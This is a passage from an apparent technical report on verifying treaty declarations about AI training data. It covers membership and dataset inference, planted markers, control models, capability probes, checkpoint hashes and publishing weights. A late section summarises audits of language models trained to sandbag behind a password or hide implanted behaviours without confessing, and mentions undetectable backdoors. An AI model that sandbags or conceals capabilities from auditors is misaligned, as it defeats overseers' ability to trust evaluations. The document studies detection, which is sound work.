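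Wang and colleagues describe how Das and colleagues demonstrated the problem on WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark of this kind. A simple classifier that counted words, without using the language model, identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, far better than the best published membership test. Duan and colleagues found the same effect when they replaced unseen Wikipedia text from the same period with articles from August 2023 onwards, which raised the AUC of one test on the largest Pythia model from 0.58 to 0.80.

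As a control, *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of Wikipedia text that the Pythia models had never trained on, one old and one new. The test still identified the old set as training data, with an AUC of 0.7.

A Verifier could easily repeat the mistake with proteins. It might test whether a model was trained on the declared UniProt release by comparing the model's performance on that release with its performance on sequences added to UniProt later. The later sequences may come from different organisms, and the model could perform worse on them for that reason alone. Records set aside at random using the committed seed make a fairer comparison.

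### Pooling weak signals

Dataset inference tests whether a whole collection was in the training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes this as a much easier statistical problem than testing a single item, since a signal that is useless for one item can become clear when the tester averages it over many.

Suppose that training on an item lowers its score by only a tenth of the standard deviation between items. For a single item this gives an AUC of 0.53, typical of the results above. If the tester compares n items from the suspected collection with n similar unseen items, the expected difference between the averages, measured in standard errors, is

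z = 0.1 × √(n/2).

| Items in each set | z | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.07 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | Less than one in a trillion |

Maini and colleagues combine 52 scores for each item. They use half the items to learn which scores are informative for that kind of text, and the other half for the final test, a standard comparison of two averages. On the largest Pythia model, 1,000 items were enough to recognise the training data in all 20 parts of the dataset, and about 100 were enough for more than half of them. The test raised no false alarms when they compared two sets of unseen text. They counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection. That threshold is too lenient for accusing a government, although many of their p-values were far lower.

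The most careful experiment so far is by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, after replacing a small part of the data with their own documents. They paired candidate documents by source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair by coin flip. The original developers' run, with the same seed and otherwise identical data, was the control.

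Even with this nearly perfect control, testing documents one at a time identified only 3.8% of those used in training, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. If one candidate document in 100 had really been used, only about 4% of the flagged documents would be genuine. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rare training items and recommends using LiRA's scores to rank items for further study. But when Banaei and colleagues pooled their documents, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Reaching the same detection rate took 14 pairs when the control had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when the control was the checkpoint from before this stage of training.

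Pooling also magnifies every other difference between the two sets. If the suspected items are slightly easier than the unseen ones, a large enough sample will produce a convincing false alarm, and *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) warns of this. The unseen set must come from the same source and never have been public, which is hard to arrange after the model has been trained. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) explores using artificial text instead.

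### The objection that such tests prove nothing

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that none of this amounts to proof. To accuse a developer, the tester must show that a model trained without the data would rarely have given the same result. The false-positive rate is therefore

FPR = Pr(the test is positive | the developer trained without x),

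where the probability is over repeated training runs. To estimate it, the tester would have to train new models on everything except x. An outsider who suspects a commercial chatbot doesn't know what the rest of its data was, and could not afford to repeat the training anyway.

Testing a model on other unseen items does not show how often the test would wrongly flag a particular item. Zhang and colleagues imagine an article on which half of all models have an unusually low loss by chance, although none was trained on it. If the tester tries a hundred other unseen articles and finds no such cases, the estimated false-positive rate is zero, while the true rate for this article is 50%. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to limit the expected share of flagged items that were not in the training data. To meet Zhang and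 colleagues' objection, this guarantee would have to hold over repeated training runs as well as over items.

Maini and colleagues suggest comparing a published book with its unpublished drafts, but this comparison can also mislead. Even a model that was never trained on the Harry Potter books would assign the name "Harry Potter" a higher probability than an equally plausible name the author rejected, because reviews and encyclopaedia articles mention it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag unseen items that closely resemble training items, so an accused company could discredit the tester in front of a judge.

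Both difficulties largely disappear when the question is whether a protein model was trained on any English text. If a model can output facts about Harry Potter only because it was trained on reviews, a copyright claimant would be wrong to conclude that it was trained on the books, but the Verifier would be right to conclude that it was trained on undeclared text.

The main objection is also much weaker under a treaty. Zhang and colleagues accept that membership inference is sound when the tester can repeat the training with and without the data in question. A Verifier with the declared data and code can do this, and narrow runs take little enough compute to repeat.

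### Markers planted in advance

Zhang and colleagues also describe a test that needs no retraining. Before publishing a document, its owner adds a marker chosen at random from a large set, such as a nine-digit number. Once the model is finished, the owner computes its loss on the real marker and on the alternatives, and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never saw the marker, the real one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. When the set contains N candidates and the owner raises an alarm only if the real marker is among the lowest k,

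FPR ≤ k / N.

If the marker ranks among the lowest 100 of 10,000 candidates, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. This bound holds only if the marker is truly random and has no influence on the rest of the training data, so it should be something nobody would read or quote.

A second option is a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words throughout a text. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected a watermark in a model when only 5% of the training text carried it. *LexiMark* (2025) similarly replaces selected words in a text, and gave a significant result on a fine-tuned language model with as few as six records per group. A third option is to make the model reproduce a long passage word for word, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. This works only if the model has memorised the passage very strongly. Hayes and colleagues examined the training items that LiRA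 had correctly identified most confidently, and estimated that extracting even the easiest would take more than 230,000 attempts.

Under a treaty, the Verifier could place random markers on many public web pages and commit to the list in advance. If a protein model recognised these markers, the Prover would find it very hard to explain why. But the method catches only a Prover who used those pages after the markers appeared and did not filter the markers out. It would miss training on copies collected earlier, and much useful text is older than any treaty.

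Markers may be more useful inside the declared dataset. The two sides could add a few hundred random amino-acid sequences before the Prover commits to the data. If the finished model treated these like any other random sequences, it probably did not train on the dataset as declared. Banaei and colleagues found that most documents became detectable after a model had trained on them four to eight times, and the protein run would make about ten passes over its data. Proteins are far shorter than the scientific papers used in that study, so each marker would give a weaker signal, but the Verifier could combine the results from many markers. This test can provide evidence that the model trained on the declared data, but it cannot show that the model trained on nothing else.

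### Control models trained on the declared data

To test exclusivity, the Verifier can run the model on many kinds of ordinary text and check whether it handles them better than a protein model should. The Verifier doesn't need to guess which documents the Prover used. The natural design has four steps.

1. The Verifier trains several control models with the declared code, data and settings, but with different random seeds.
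2. It collects passages of English, other languages and computer code, and makes a second copy of each passage with the letters shuffled.
3. For every model, it measures how much lower the loss is on the real passages than on the shuffled ones. Shuffling keeps the frequency of each letter the same, so a large gain suggests that the model has learned something about spelling or grammar.
4. It compares the gain of the Prover's model with the gains of the controls.

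The controls also account for text that the Prover did declare, such as species names, because they have read it too.

If the Prover was honest, its model is just one more draw from the same process. With K controls, the chance that it shows the largest gain of all is

1 / (K + 1).

Nineteen controls therefore give a false-positive rate of 5%, and 99 give 1%. For the protein example, these would cost $2.2 million and $11.4 million. A Verifier needs far fewer controls if it assumes that the gains follow a normal distribution. Suppose five controls, costing $575,000 in total, have an average gain of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the Prover's model has a gain of 0.50. About one in 37,000 honest runs would show a gain at least that large. If the Verifier tried twenty kinds of text and reported only the most suspicious result, it should multiply that probability by twenty.

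Re-executing the whole run takes no more compute than training a single control model and is a more direct check. Control models are therefore most useful when re-execution is impossible, for instance because the Prover did not keep its checkpoints or lets the Verifier query the model but not copy it.

Banaei and colleagues came close to this design, but their model was a general one that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. One of their results is still encouraging. Scientific papers that they had never inserted were also easier for the altered model to predict than for the control, by 0.042 per token, because the altered model had been trained on other documents of the same kind. Papers that had been inserted gained only a further 0.023. The gain on papers that were never inserted can mislead a copyright claimant because it can look like evidence of copying, but it is the signal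 a Verifier needs, because the Verifier can detect it without guessing exactly which texts were used in training.

The inserted documents totaled 67 million tokens. Training the example protein model on that much text would take about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or 1/2,500 of the reporting threshold in the MIRI draft. A protein model never trained on English should respond at least as strongly to its first millions of words as a model already trained on trillions, so the design might be more sensitive than a treaty needs. None of these studies tested it on a narrow model, and the two sides would have to calibrate it by training control models on known amounts of text.

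### Tests on biological models

Researchers have begun to ask similar questions about DNA models. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) examines how much these models memorise, and *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) examines whether an outsider can recover their training sequences.

Results on DNA might not carry over to proteins, where unseen records often have close relatives in the training data. They also would not show whether a model was trained only on the declared data, because recognising a sequence from the declared domain is a different task from detecting one from outside it.

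### Positive and negative results

A clear positive result from the control design would be strong evidence that the declaration was false. The Verifier could give the passages and the control models to a third country, which could repeat the measurement in a few hours. The Prover would then have to explain how a model trained only on proteins had learned to predict text.

A negative result is much less informative. The Verifier may have tried English prose when the Prover used Chinese text or computer code. Traces also fade as training continues. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the run lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end, although most of the remaining effect survived later fine-tuning. A model that began as a chatbot and then read a trillion tokens of proteins might have an ordinary loss on English. If the Prover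 has also replaced the vocabulary with one that cannot encode text, the Verifier cannot measure that loss.

Suppose the Verifier initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the declaration is false. Its test has a 1% false-positive rate and detects 80% of additions of the kinds it covers, but those kinds make up only a fifth of what the Prover might have used, so the test catches about 16% of false declarations. A positive result would raise the Verifier's estimate from 10% to 64%, but a negative result would lower it only to 8.6%.

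## Testing checkpoints for capabilities the declared data cannot explain

If a protein model can pick the right ending for an English sentence or complete a line of code, it was probably trained on some English or code. Failure on these tests is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because the model may have a skill that the tests don't elicit. Both inferences assume that a skill depends on the right kind of training data, and that omitting that data leaves a gap tests can find. Researchers have recently checked this assumption by deliberately removing training data.

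### Whether missing data leave a missing skill

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Each run took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, within the monitored band of the MIRI draft. Before training the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document with several terms linked to biological threats, which made up 8–9% of the total. They tested each model on biology questions by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The filtered models did no better than guessing, and their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

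Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the running example. It compares models of the ESM2 design trained with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The strictest filter removed 4.8% of the sequences. At 650 million parameters, the filtered model's loss on unseen viral proteins was 0.16 higher than the unfiltered model's, while the difference on other proteins was less than 0.01. The gap on viral proteins widened with each increase in model size.

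Some tests did not show the gap. When the models predicted how mutations affect viral proteins, filtering made a significant difference only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Even at the largest size, most of the difference came from retroviruses, the family whose sequences the unfiltered models predicted best, and there was almost none for the influenza family. Missing data therefore leave a visible gap only where the model would otherwise have performed well. A Verifier should test for skills that any model of that size would pick up from text, such as spelling and simple grammar, not expert knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

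In a real example of such an exclusion, Evo 2's developers left out, for safety reasons, the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter version against laboratory measurements of mutations in human viruses. The average correlation was 0.034, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. This fits the declared exclusion, but as Maiwald and colleagues note, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if those genomes had been included.

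### Direct tests

The simplest method only requires permission to send the model inputs and read its probabilities. The Verifier could take 1,000 easy English sentences with four possible endings each, and count how often the model gives the right ending the highest probability. A model that has not learned English should score about 25%, and would score 29% or more by chance about once in 500 tries. If each sentence takes about 50 tokens, the test would take roughly ten seconds on one H100 for the 10-billion-parameter protein model.

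A clearly positive result is easy to explain to a third country. But the Verifier first has to rule out declared sources of English, such as the annotations in UniProt, and skills learned from proteins that carry over to English. For example, a model that has learned to copy repeated stretches of a protein sequence might also copy a repeated English phrase.

Test questions should not include their answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on biology questions when they also received a passage containing the answer, because they could still extract it from the text. This matters less with a protein model, which would need some English to use the passage, an ability its declared data would not explain.

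A score near 25% is much weaker evidence. As with the loss-based tests, the Verifier may have picked the wrong language, or the vocabulary may be unable to encode the questions. The model might also know too little English to pass.

### Probes of internal activations

With access to the model's internals, the Verifier can look for knowledge that does not reach the output. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts some property of the input from these numbers:

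y = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, y is the predicted property, and the tester fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. To look for knowledge of English, the tester could use y to mark whether an English sentence is in its normal order or scrambled.

Wei and colleagues used probes to look for knowledge of human viruses in Evo 2, whose training data had been filtered to exclude them. They fitted a probe to the model's activations on 5,600 mutations with known effects and tested it on other mutations. The model's own output had been almost useless for predicting these effects, but the probe predicted them about as well as a model trained without the filter. A second probe found information about how deadly different influenza viruses were to mice.

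If the exclusion was complete, these probes found useful signals about viruses in a model that had never trained on those viruses. This is plausible because all organisms share much of their molecular biology, and because the probes learned from thousands of labelled viral examples. A successful probe is therefore evidence that the Prover used undeclared data only when the same probe, fitted to the same examples, does much worse on a control model known to have trained only on the declared data.

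In the protein experiment, which had such controls, filtering made only a modest difference to what probes could find. Maiwald and colleagues used probes to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. For the 3-billion-parameter model, removing all viral proteins from the training data reduced the probes' precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points.

### Comparing how fast models learn text

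A Verifier with a copy of the weights can also train the model briefly on the suspect domain. If the model's vocabulary excludes text, the Verifier first attaches new input and output layers. It then trains a second model, with the same architecture but random starting weights, on the same text and compares how fast the two improve. If the Prover's model learns much faster, its earlier training gave it a head start that the Prover has to explain.

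*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to measure this head start in units of data. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the additional amount of data that a model starting from scratch would need to match the pretrained one. If the Prover's model reaches a certain loss after 20 million tokens of English and the twin needs 100 million, the head start is worth 80 million tokens. Training both 10-billion-parameter models on 300 million tokens each would take about 25 GPU-hours and cost about $70 at the lower rental price used earlier.

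Hernandez and colleagues pretrained models on English text and then trained them on Python code. When Python was scarce, the results followed the formula

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β.

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in the second stage, and N is the number of parameters. For this pair of domains, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. One model with 40 million parameters was trained on 300,000 characters of Python but did as well as if it had been trained on about 300 million more. The fitted formula gives about half that figure, so it is only a rough guide to individual cases.

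The exponent α is smaller when the two domains are closer. A Verifier could estimate α by retraining the model on several amounts of text. Hernandez and colleagues studied only transfer to Python, and nobody seems to have measured the coefficients for transfer from proteins to English.

They also checked whether stray Python in the English dataset could explain the head start. Before any retraining, their larger models handled Python about as well as models trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the English data. When they deliberately added that much Python to the English, the effective amount rose by a factor of 4.5. It would only have doubled if stray code were the whole explanation, so they concluded that most of the head start came from the English itself. This suggests to a Verifier that a fraction of a percent of undeclared data can produce a measurable change, but also that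 a model can gain a head start in a domain without training on data from that domain.

The comparison works best with small amounts of text, because a long retraining test could hide a real head start. Hernandez and colleagues found that small models trained on very large amounts of Python ended up worse if they had first been trained on English than if they had started from scratch. The researchers call this ossification, because the earlier training seems to make the weights harder to change.

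*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula, which includes the amount of earlier training:

L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E.

L is the loss after retraining, p is the number of tokens in the first stage, f is the amount of data in the second, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. G, the transfer gap, is the part that remains however much data the first stage uses. If G is large for proteins and English, as seems likely, even a trillion tokens of protein data could not replace much English text. A big head start would then be hard to attribute to the protein data.

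### Absent skills and suppressed skills

Learning speed can also help distinguish a model that never had a skill from one trained to hide it. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models trained on the biology documents and then put through circuit breaking, which is training meant to scramble the processing of a chosen topic. Both kinds did badly on the biology tests. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly restored the circuit-broken models' suppressed knowledge but did not change the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 updates on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

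Maiwald and colleagues judged filtering less favourably as a safeguard than O'Brien and colleagues did, since retraining on viral proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time. The two groups differ mainly in what they count as expensive, because the amounts of retraining were similar. O'Brien and colleagues used about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per run, and the largest protein model needed between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP.

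The protein result shows that fast learning does not prove concealment. Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model took at most 0.4% as much training as it originally received, although it had certainly not read the viral proteins before. Evo 2 also improved quickly. Wei and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.164 after about 29 GPU-hours of retraining, up from 0.034. Training on some species of virus soon improved predictions for a closely related species that they had held back, but it helped much less when they held back a whole genus, the next larger group. A head start is therefore least surprising in a domain close to the declared one, and it would be more surprising in a distant domain, such as English for a protein model.

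### Head starts from data other than text

An honest Prover could still argue that training on proteins makes a model better at learning language. Results from other kinds of data give this idea some support. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) found in *Learning Music Helps You Read* that models trained first on music or Java code later predicted natural language better, even though the two training stages shared no vocabulary.

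*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters learned web text, mathematics and code up to 1.6 times as fast after first training on patterns from grids of cells that change according to simple rules. These patterns worked better as a first stage than ordinary text did. A Verifier therefore cannot assume that a model has trained on text just because it learns such material somewhat faster than an untrained model would.

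Proteins seem to help much less. In *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language*, Chiang and Lee (2020) trained models on several kinds of data before fine-tuning them on eight English tasks. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on proteins from Swiss-Prot and then on Chinese, Dutch and English. They replaced the input layer before the language stage, as a Verifier might have to do.

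| Data in the first stage | Average score on English tasks (Chiang and Lee) | Later loss on language (Veitsman and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.54 | Baseline |
| Proteins | 0.55 | Slightly better |
| Random tokens or numbers | 0.58 | Slightly better |
| English | 0.72 | Much better |

Training on proteins first helped no more than training on random data in either experiment, so the small gain probably has little to do with biology. Veitsman and colleagues suggest that even a simple change to the starting weights can make later training easier. They also found that training on proteins did not reliably improve scores on tests of grammar and reading, and that the weights changed as much during the language stage as those of a model with no earlier training.

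These models were small, with about 100 million parameters, and Swiss-Prot is tiny compared with the data in the running example. The effect might be larger in a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Comparison with a randomly initialised twin cannot settle this, because it measures the whole head start, not just the part due to training on proteins. The Verifier also needs a protein model of similar size that it knows was trained only on declared data. This could be a control model it trains on the declared data, or a model from an earlier run that it has already repeated in full.

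### Audits of models built to hide something

A Prover might train its model to sandbag, which means performing below its real ability in the Verifier's tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well auditors can detect this. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic, split into two teams. One team prepared five versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters. Two versions underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but some had unusual behaviors meant to confuse the auditors.

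After 160 hours of work without retraining the models, the auditing team classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. With retraining allowed and another 80 hours, it classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than the average for random guessing. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but false accusations would be a serious problem under a treaty.

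Of the individual methods, ordinary questioning did worst, because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate the answers of a genuinely weaker model. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tests, but harmless habits such as using double negatives also triggered them. Retraining worked best. Training on a single correct example from a test restored both sandbagging models' full performance on that test. But retraining sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement alone did not show that a model had been hiding anything.

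Retraining a model on one task did not help it with a different task it was failing. A model that conceals its ability to write Python might therefore pass a retraining test on English prose. A Verifier who must guess what the Prover added should retrain separate copies on several languages and kinds of code.

Other audits looked for hidden behaviours, such as an undeclared goal or habit. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 language models that researchers trained to have such behaviours and not to confess to them. An automated investigator's success varied greatly with how a behaviour was taught. It found behaviours learned from written documents more easily than those learned from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made behaviours harder to find. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only query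 the model.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a higher success rate for a method that retrains only a few of a model's weights. The researchers screened 13 *AuditBench* models and kept the seven that clearly showed their implanted behaviour when triggered, and the method worked on all seven. With so few cases, the true success rate could be as low as 65%, and the screening left out models in which the behaviour was faint.

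This research includes no comparable audit of a protein model trained to hide its English. Unlike the teams that prepared these language models, the Prover would have to record in the training transcript any extra training used to hide a skill, and re-execution or code review could expose it. A Verifier who has only the finished model could not make these checks.

### Testing checkpoints from during the run

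Checkpoints let the Verifier test the model before any late training has concealed or erased a skill. Many methods of suppressing knowledge are applied to a finished model, so an earlier checkpoint would still show the knowledge. Knowledge also fades without anyone trying to hide it. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the signal soon after the early insertions would have been about five times as strong as the signal at the end.

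The Verifier can also learn from how capabilities change between checkpoints. In an honest protein run, the model's ability to predict English should stay close to the control's throughout. If it improves suddenly between two checkpoints, the Verifier knows which segment to re-run. If it is highest at the first checkpoint and then declines, the run probably started from weights already trained on some English. A change can also build up gradually over a run. When Maiwald and colleagues tested saved copies of their 650-million-parameter models, the filtered model fell further behind on viral proteins at every test until the end of training, while the difference on other proteins stayed below 0.006.

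Direct tests are quick enough to run on every checkpoint. Testing 1,000 checkpoints of the protein model at ten seconds each would take about three GPU-hours, plus the time to load the files. The Verifier could then reserve brief retraining for the first checkpoint, the last one and a few that it picks at random.

Test results are evidence about the declared run only if the checkpoints came from that run. The MIRI draft lets inspectors request checkpoints, but a Prover could train a small protein model only on the declared data, alongside the real model, and submit the small model's checkpoints instead. This would conceal whatever the real model had learned. Inspectors could detect a substitute of the wrong size by checking its architecture and number of parameters, but these checks would not expose a full-sized substitute.

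The Verifier can guard against this with the checkpoint hashes that the Prover publishes during training. It checks each checkpoint it receives against the published hash, then re-runs the training segments just before and after that checkpoint to confirm that it follows from the previous one and leads to the next. For the protein model, re-running two segments takes about 84 GPU-hours and costs about $230. To confirm that the checkpoint comes from the run that produced the finished model, the Verifier would also have to check the remaining segments, or at least a sample of them.

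The hash also helps defend a positive result against accusations of tampering. If the Verifier finds that a checkpoint can complete Python programs, the Prover may claim that the Verifier trained it to do so after receiving the file. A third country can compare the file's hash with the one the Prover published during training, and repeat the test on an unaltered copy.

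## Publishing the weights so that outsiders can check

A third country can repeat the Verifier's tests only if it has a copy of the model. A treaty could ensure this by requiring the Prover to publish the weights of every exempt model. Anyone could then download the file, check that its hash matches the one the Prover committed to for the final checkpoint, and look for traces of undeclared text or for skills that training on protein data could not have produced. No state would need the right to inspect another state's data centres to run these checks.

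A hash of the full checkpoint won't match a hash of the published weights, because the checkpoint contains more than the weights. Developers also often convert weights to another file format before release, which changes the hash. The Prover should therefore hash the weights separately, in exactly the form it will publish.

I know of no treaty proposal that makes publication a condition of an exemption, though some ideas come close. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats openness itself as a form of governance, because outsiders can find flaws in an open model that they could not find in a closed one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that companies could attest to how they trained and tested each new model when they release it, with or without a treaty. By contrast, Article XIII of the MIRI draft by Scher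 and colleagues gives states no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees.

### Four degrees of release

What outsiders can test depends on what the Prover publishes along with the weights.

| Published material | Data use | Exclusivity | Objective | Provenance | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final weights | Weak statistical tests, if the declared data are public anyway | Positive results are strong evidence, negative ones weak | Hardly testable | Match with the committed hash only | Not testable |
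| Weights and training code | As above | As above | Outsiders can read the declared loss but cannot confirm that the run used it | As above | Not testable |
| Weights, code and data | Better tests, using control models | Better tests, using control models | Outsiders can retrain and compare behaviour | As above | Size of the declared work only |
| Weights, code, data, data order and all checkpoints | Re-execution | Re-execution | Re-execution and code review | Re-execution from the starting weights | Size of the declared work only |

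Even the most basic release has to include more than the weights. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) describes an outside audit of published narrow models that predict how to run a power grid. The auditors found defects and traced them to particular input features, partly by comparing the trained models with untrained copies. This required the weights, the exact preprocessing, the order of the input columns and a working program. They suggest that owners of closed models could run the same tests internally and publish signed or hashed results. A rival state would have little reason to trust tests that the Prover ran on its own model.

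"Open data" can also be less complete than a Verifier needs. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr et al., 2026) notes that people usually count a dataset as open if the developer publishes a large portion of it. The paper classes NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 language models as fully transparent, although NVIDIA lacks the rights to redistribute some of the data. This standard is reasonable for research, but the missing portion could contain undeclared text, so a Verifier needs the complete dataset to establish exclusivity.

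EleutherAI released its Pythia models in the fullest form, with 154 checkpoints for each. *Pythia* (2023) reports that the models were trained on data in a consistent order. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the audit of OPEN-1B among many outsiders, who would each certify a few updates. OPEN-1B's published checkpoints divide the run into about 810 stretches. At the speed they measured, one H100 would need roughly a day to repeat a stretch, so 810 laboratories with one chip each could cover the whole run in that time. Under a treaty, each side would want every stretch covered by laboratories it trusts.

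Zingg and colleagues doubt that openness much reduces the need to trust a developer. They think outsiders have no practical way to confirm that published weights came from the published data, because retraining a large language model costs too much and would produce different weights anyway. Cost is a much smaller obstacle for narrow models. Repeating the protein run costs about $115,000, which many governments and some universities could afford. But at any model size, an outsider without the checkpoints and the data order can train only a similar model, not the same one.

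### Evo 2, ESM3 and AlphaFold 3

Evo 2 is the most open of the three. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, its developers released the weights, the training and inference code, and the OpenGenome2 dataset. A blog post, *Evo 2*, gives the dataset's licence as Apache 2.0, which allows copying, modification and commercial use. I know of no complete series of training checkpoints. The Arc Institute's review of the model's first year, *Evo 2*, reports over 100,000 downloads of the models from Hugging Face and more than 48,000 of the dataset. With so many copies in circulation, nobody could alter the files unnoticed, but most of these users are presumably biologists who never looked for undeclared data.

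The published figures for the training data differ. The Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* gives over 9.3 trillion nucleotides, while the software page lists a dataset of 8.8 trillion tokens. The model was probably trained on some data twice, or the two figures were counted differently. Still, training the largest version on half a trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, twelve times the reporting threshold in the MIRI draft. An outsider can count the tokens in the dataset, but would need a record of the run to find out how many times the model was trained on them.

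EvolutionaryScale published much less of ESM3. In 2024 it released a version with 1.4 billion parameters under a non-commercial licence and offered the 98-billion-parameter model only through its own service. It also removed some viral and toxin sequences from the small model's training data. Outsiders who test the open version therefore learn nothing about the larger model's training run, which exceeded 10^24 FLOP and is the one treaty inspectors would most want to check.

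Google DeepMind at first published AlphaFold 3 without code or weights and offered only a web server. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a reprint from *Nature*, reports that the company wanted to protect its commercial interests because its spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using the model to discover drugs. Scientists objected that withholding the code and weights undermined reproducibility, and in November 2024 the company released code for running the model and offered the weights on request. The request form, Google's *AlphaFold 3*, allows only non-commercial use, leaves access to Google's sole discretion and forbids using copies obtained from anyone else.

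The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) lists government bodies among the permitted users, so a treaty inspectorate might qualify. But Google could refuse it access, and if the inspectorate found something suspicious, it could not pass its copy to a third country. A treaty that relied on publication would need licence terms that let any party test the model, share copies for testing and publish the results.

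### What the reproductions of AlphaFold 3 confirm

Several groups have rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from its published description. They include a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which built Boltz-1; the Chinese company ByteDance, which built Protenix; and the academic and industrial consortium behind OpenFold3. All three released their weights under licences that permit commercial use, and the Boltz-1 team also published its training code and data. The groups report accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's on many standard tests.

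These results make AlphaFold 3's declared origins more believable, because they show that the published method and public molecular structures are enough to produce a model of about that quality without secret data. A treaty could use such work, since American and Chinese groups reached similar results separately and each government could consult researchers it trusts.

A reproduction provides very little evidence, however, that the original model was trained only on what its developer declared. If DeepMind had also trained AlphaFold 3 on something unrelated, the model might predict proteins just as well, and the reproductions would look the same. The reproductions also don't confirm how much compute the declared training needed. The Boltz-1 team reports that AlphaFold 3's training took about four times as much computing time as its own. A longer training run could easily explain the difference,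 but the comparison cannot rule out that some of the time went to other work.

An independent model can also serve as a rough control in tests for undeclared text, at no cost to the Verifier. It is a worse control than a model trained with the Prover's own code and data, because developers who reproduce a model change its design and choose their own data.

### What publication cannot reveal

The Prover decides which file to publish, so it could release a genuine protein model and withhold a second model trained on the same chips, or a version of the first trained further on other data. The hash shows that the published file is the one in the commitment, but cannot show that no other file exists. Baker and colleagues note a similar gap in checks that miss AI systems a state never makes public. Closing this gap requires evidence about the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible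 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that verifiable records of nearly all the work in a data centre could support a claim that no significant forbidden run took place there.

Extra testers tend to use the same tests, which limits how much they help. If a test covers only a fifth of what the Prover might have used, as in the earlier example, a hundred laboratories repeating it could catch at most 20% of false declarations, up from 16% with one laboratory. They could catch more by dividing the possible languages and kinds of data among themselves. False alarms also add up, as they do with repeated segment checks. If each laboratory has an independent 1% false-positive rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the hundred will flag an honest model. The treaty would need a rule that an accusation counts only after other laboratories have confirmed it on fresh test material.

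Some hidden behaviour may be impossible to detect with any test. Zingg and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a developer can plant a backdoor (a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off) that nobody can detect, even with full access to the weights. They also question whether openness deters a developer who expects the available tests to fail.

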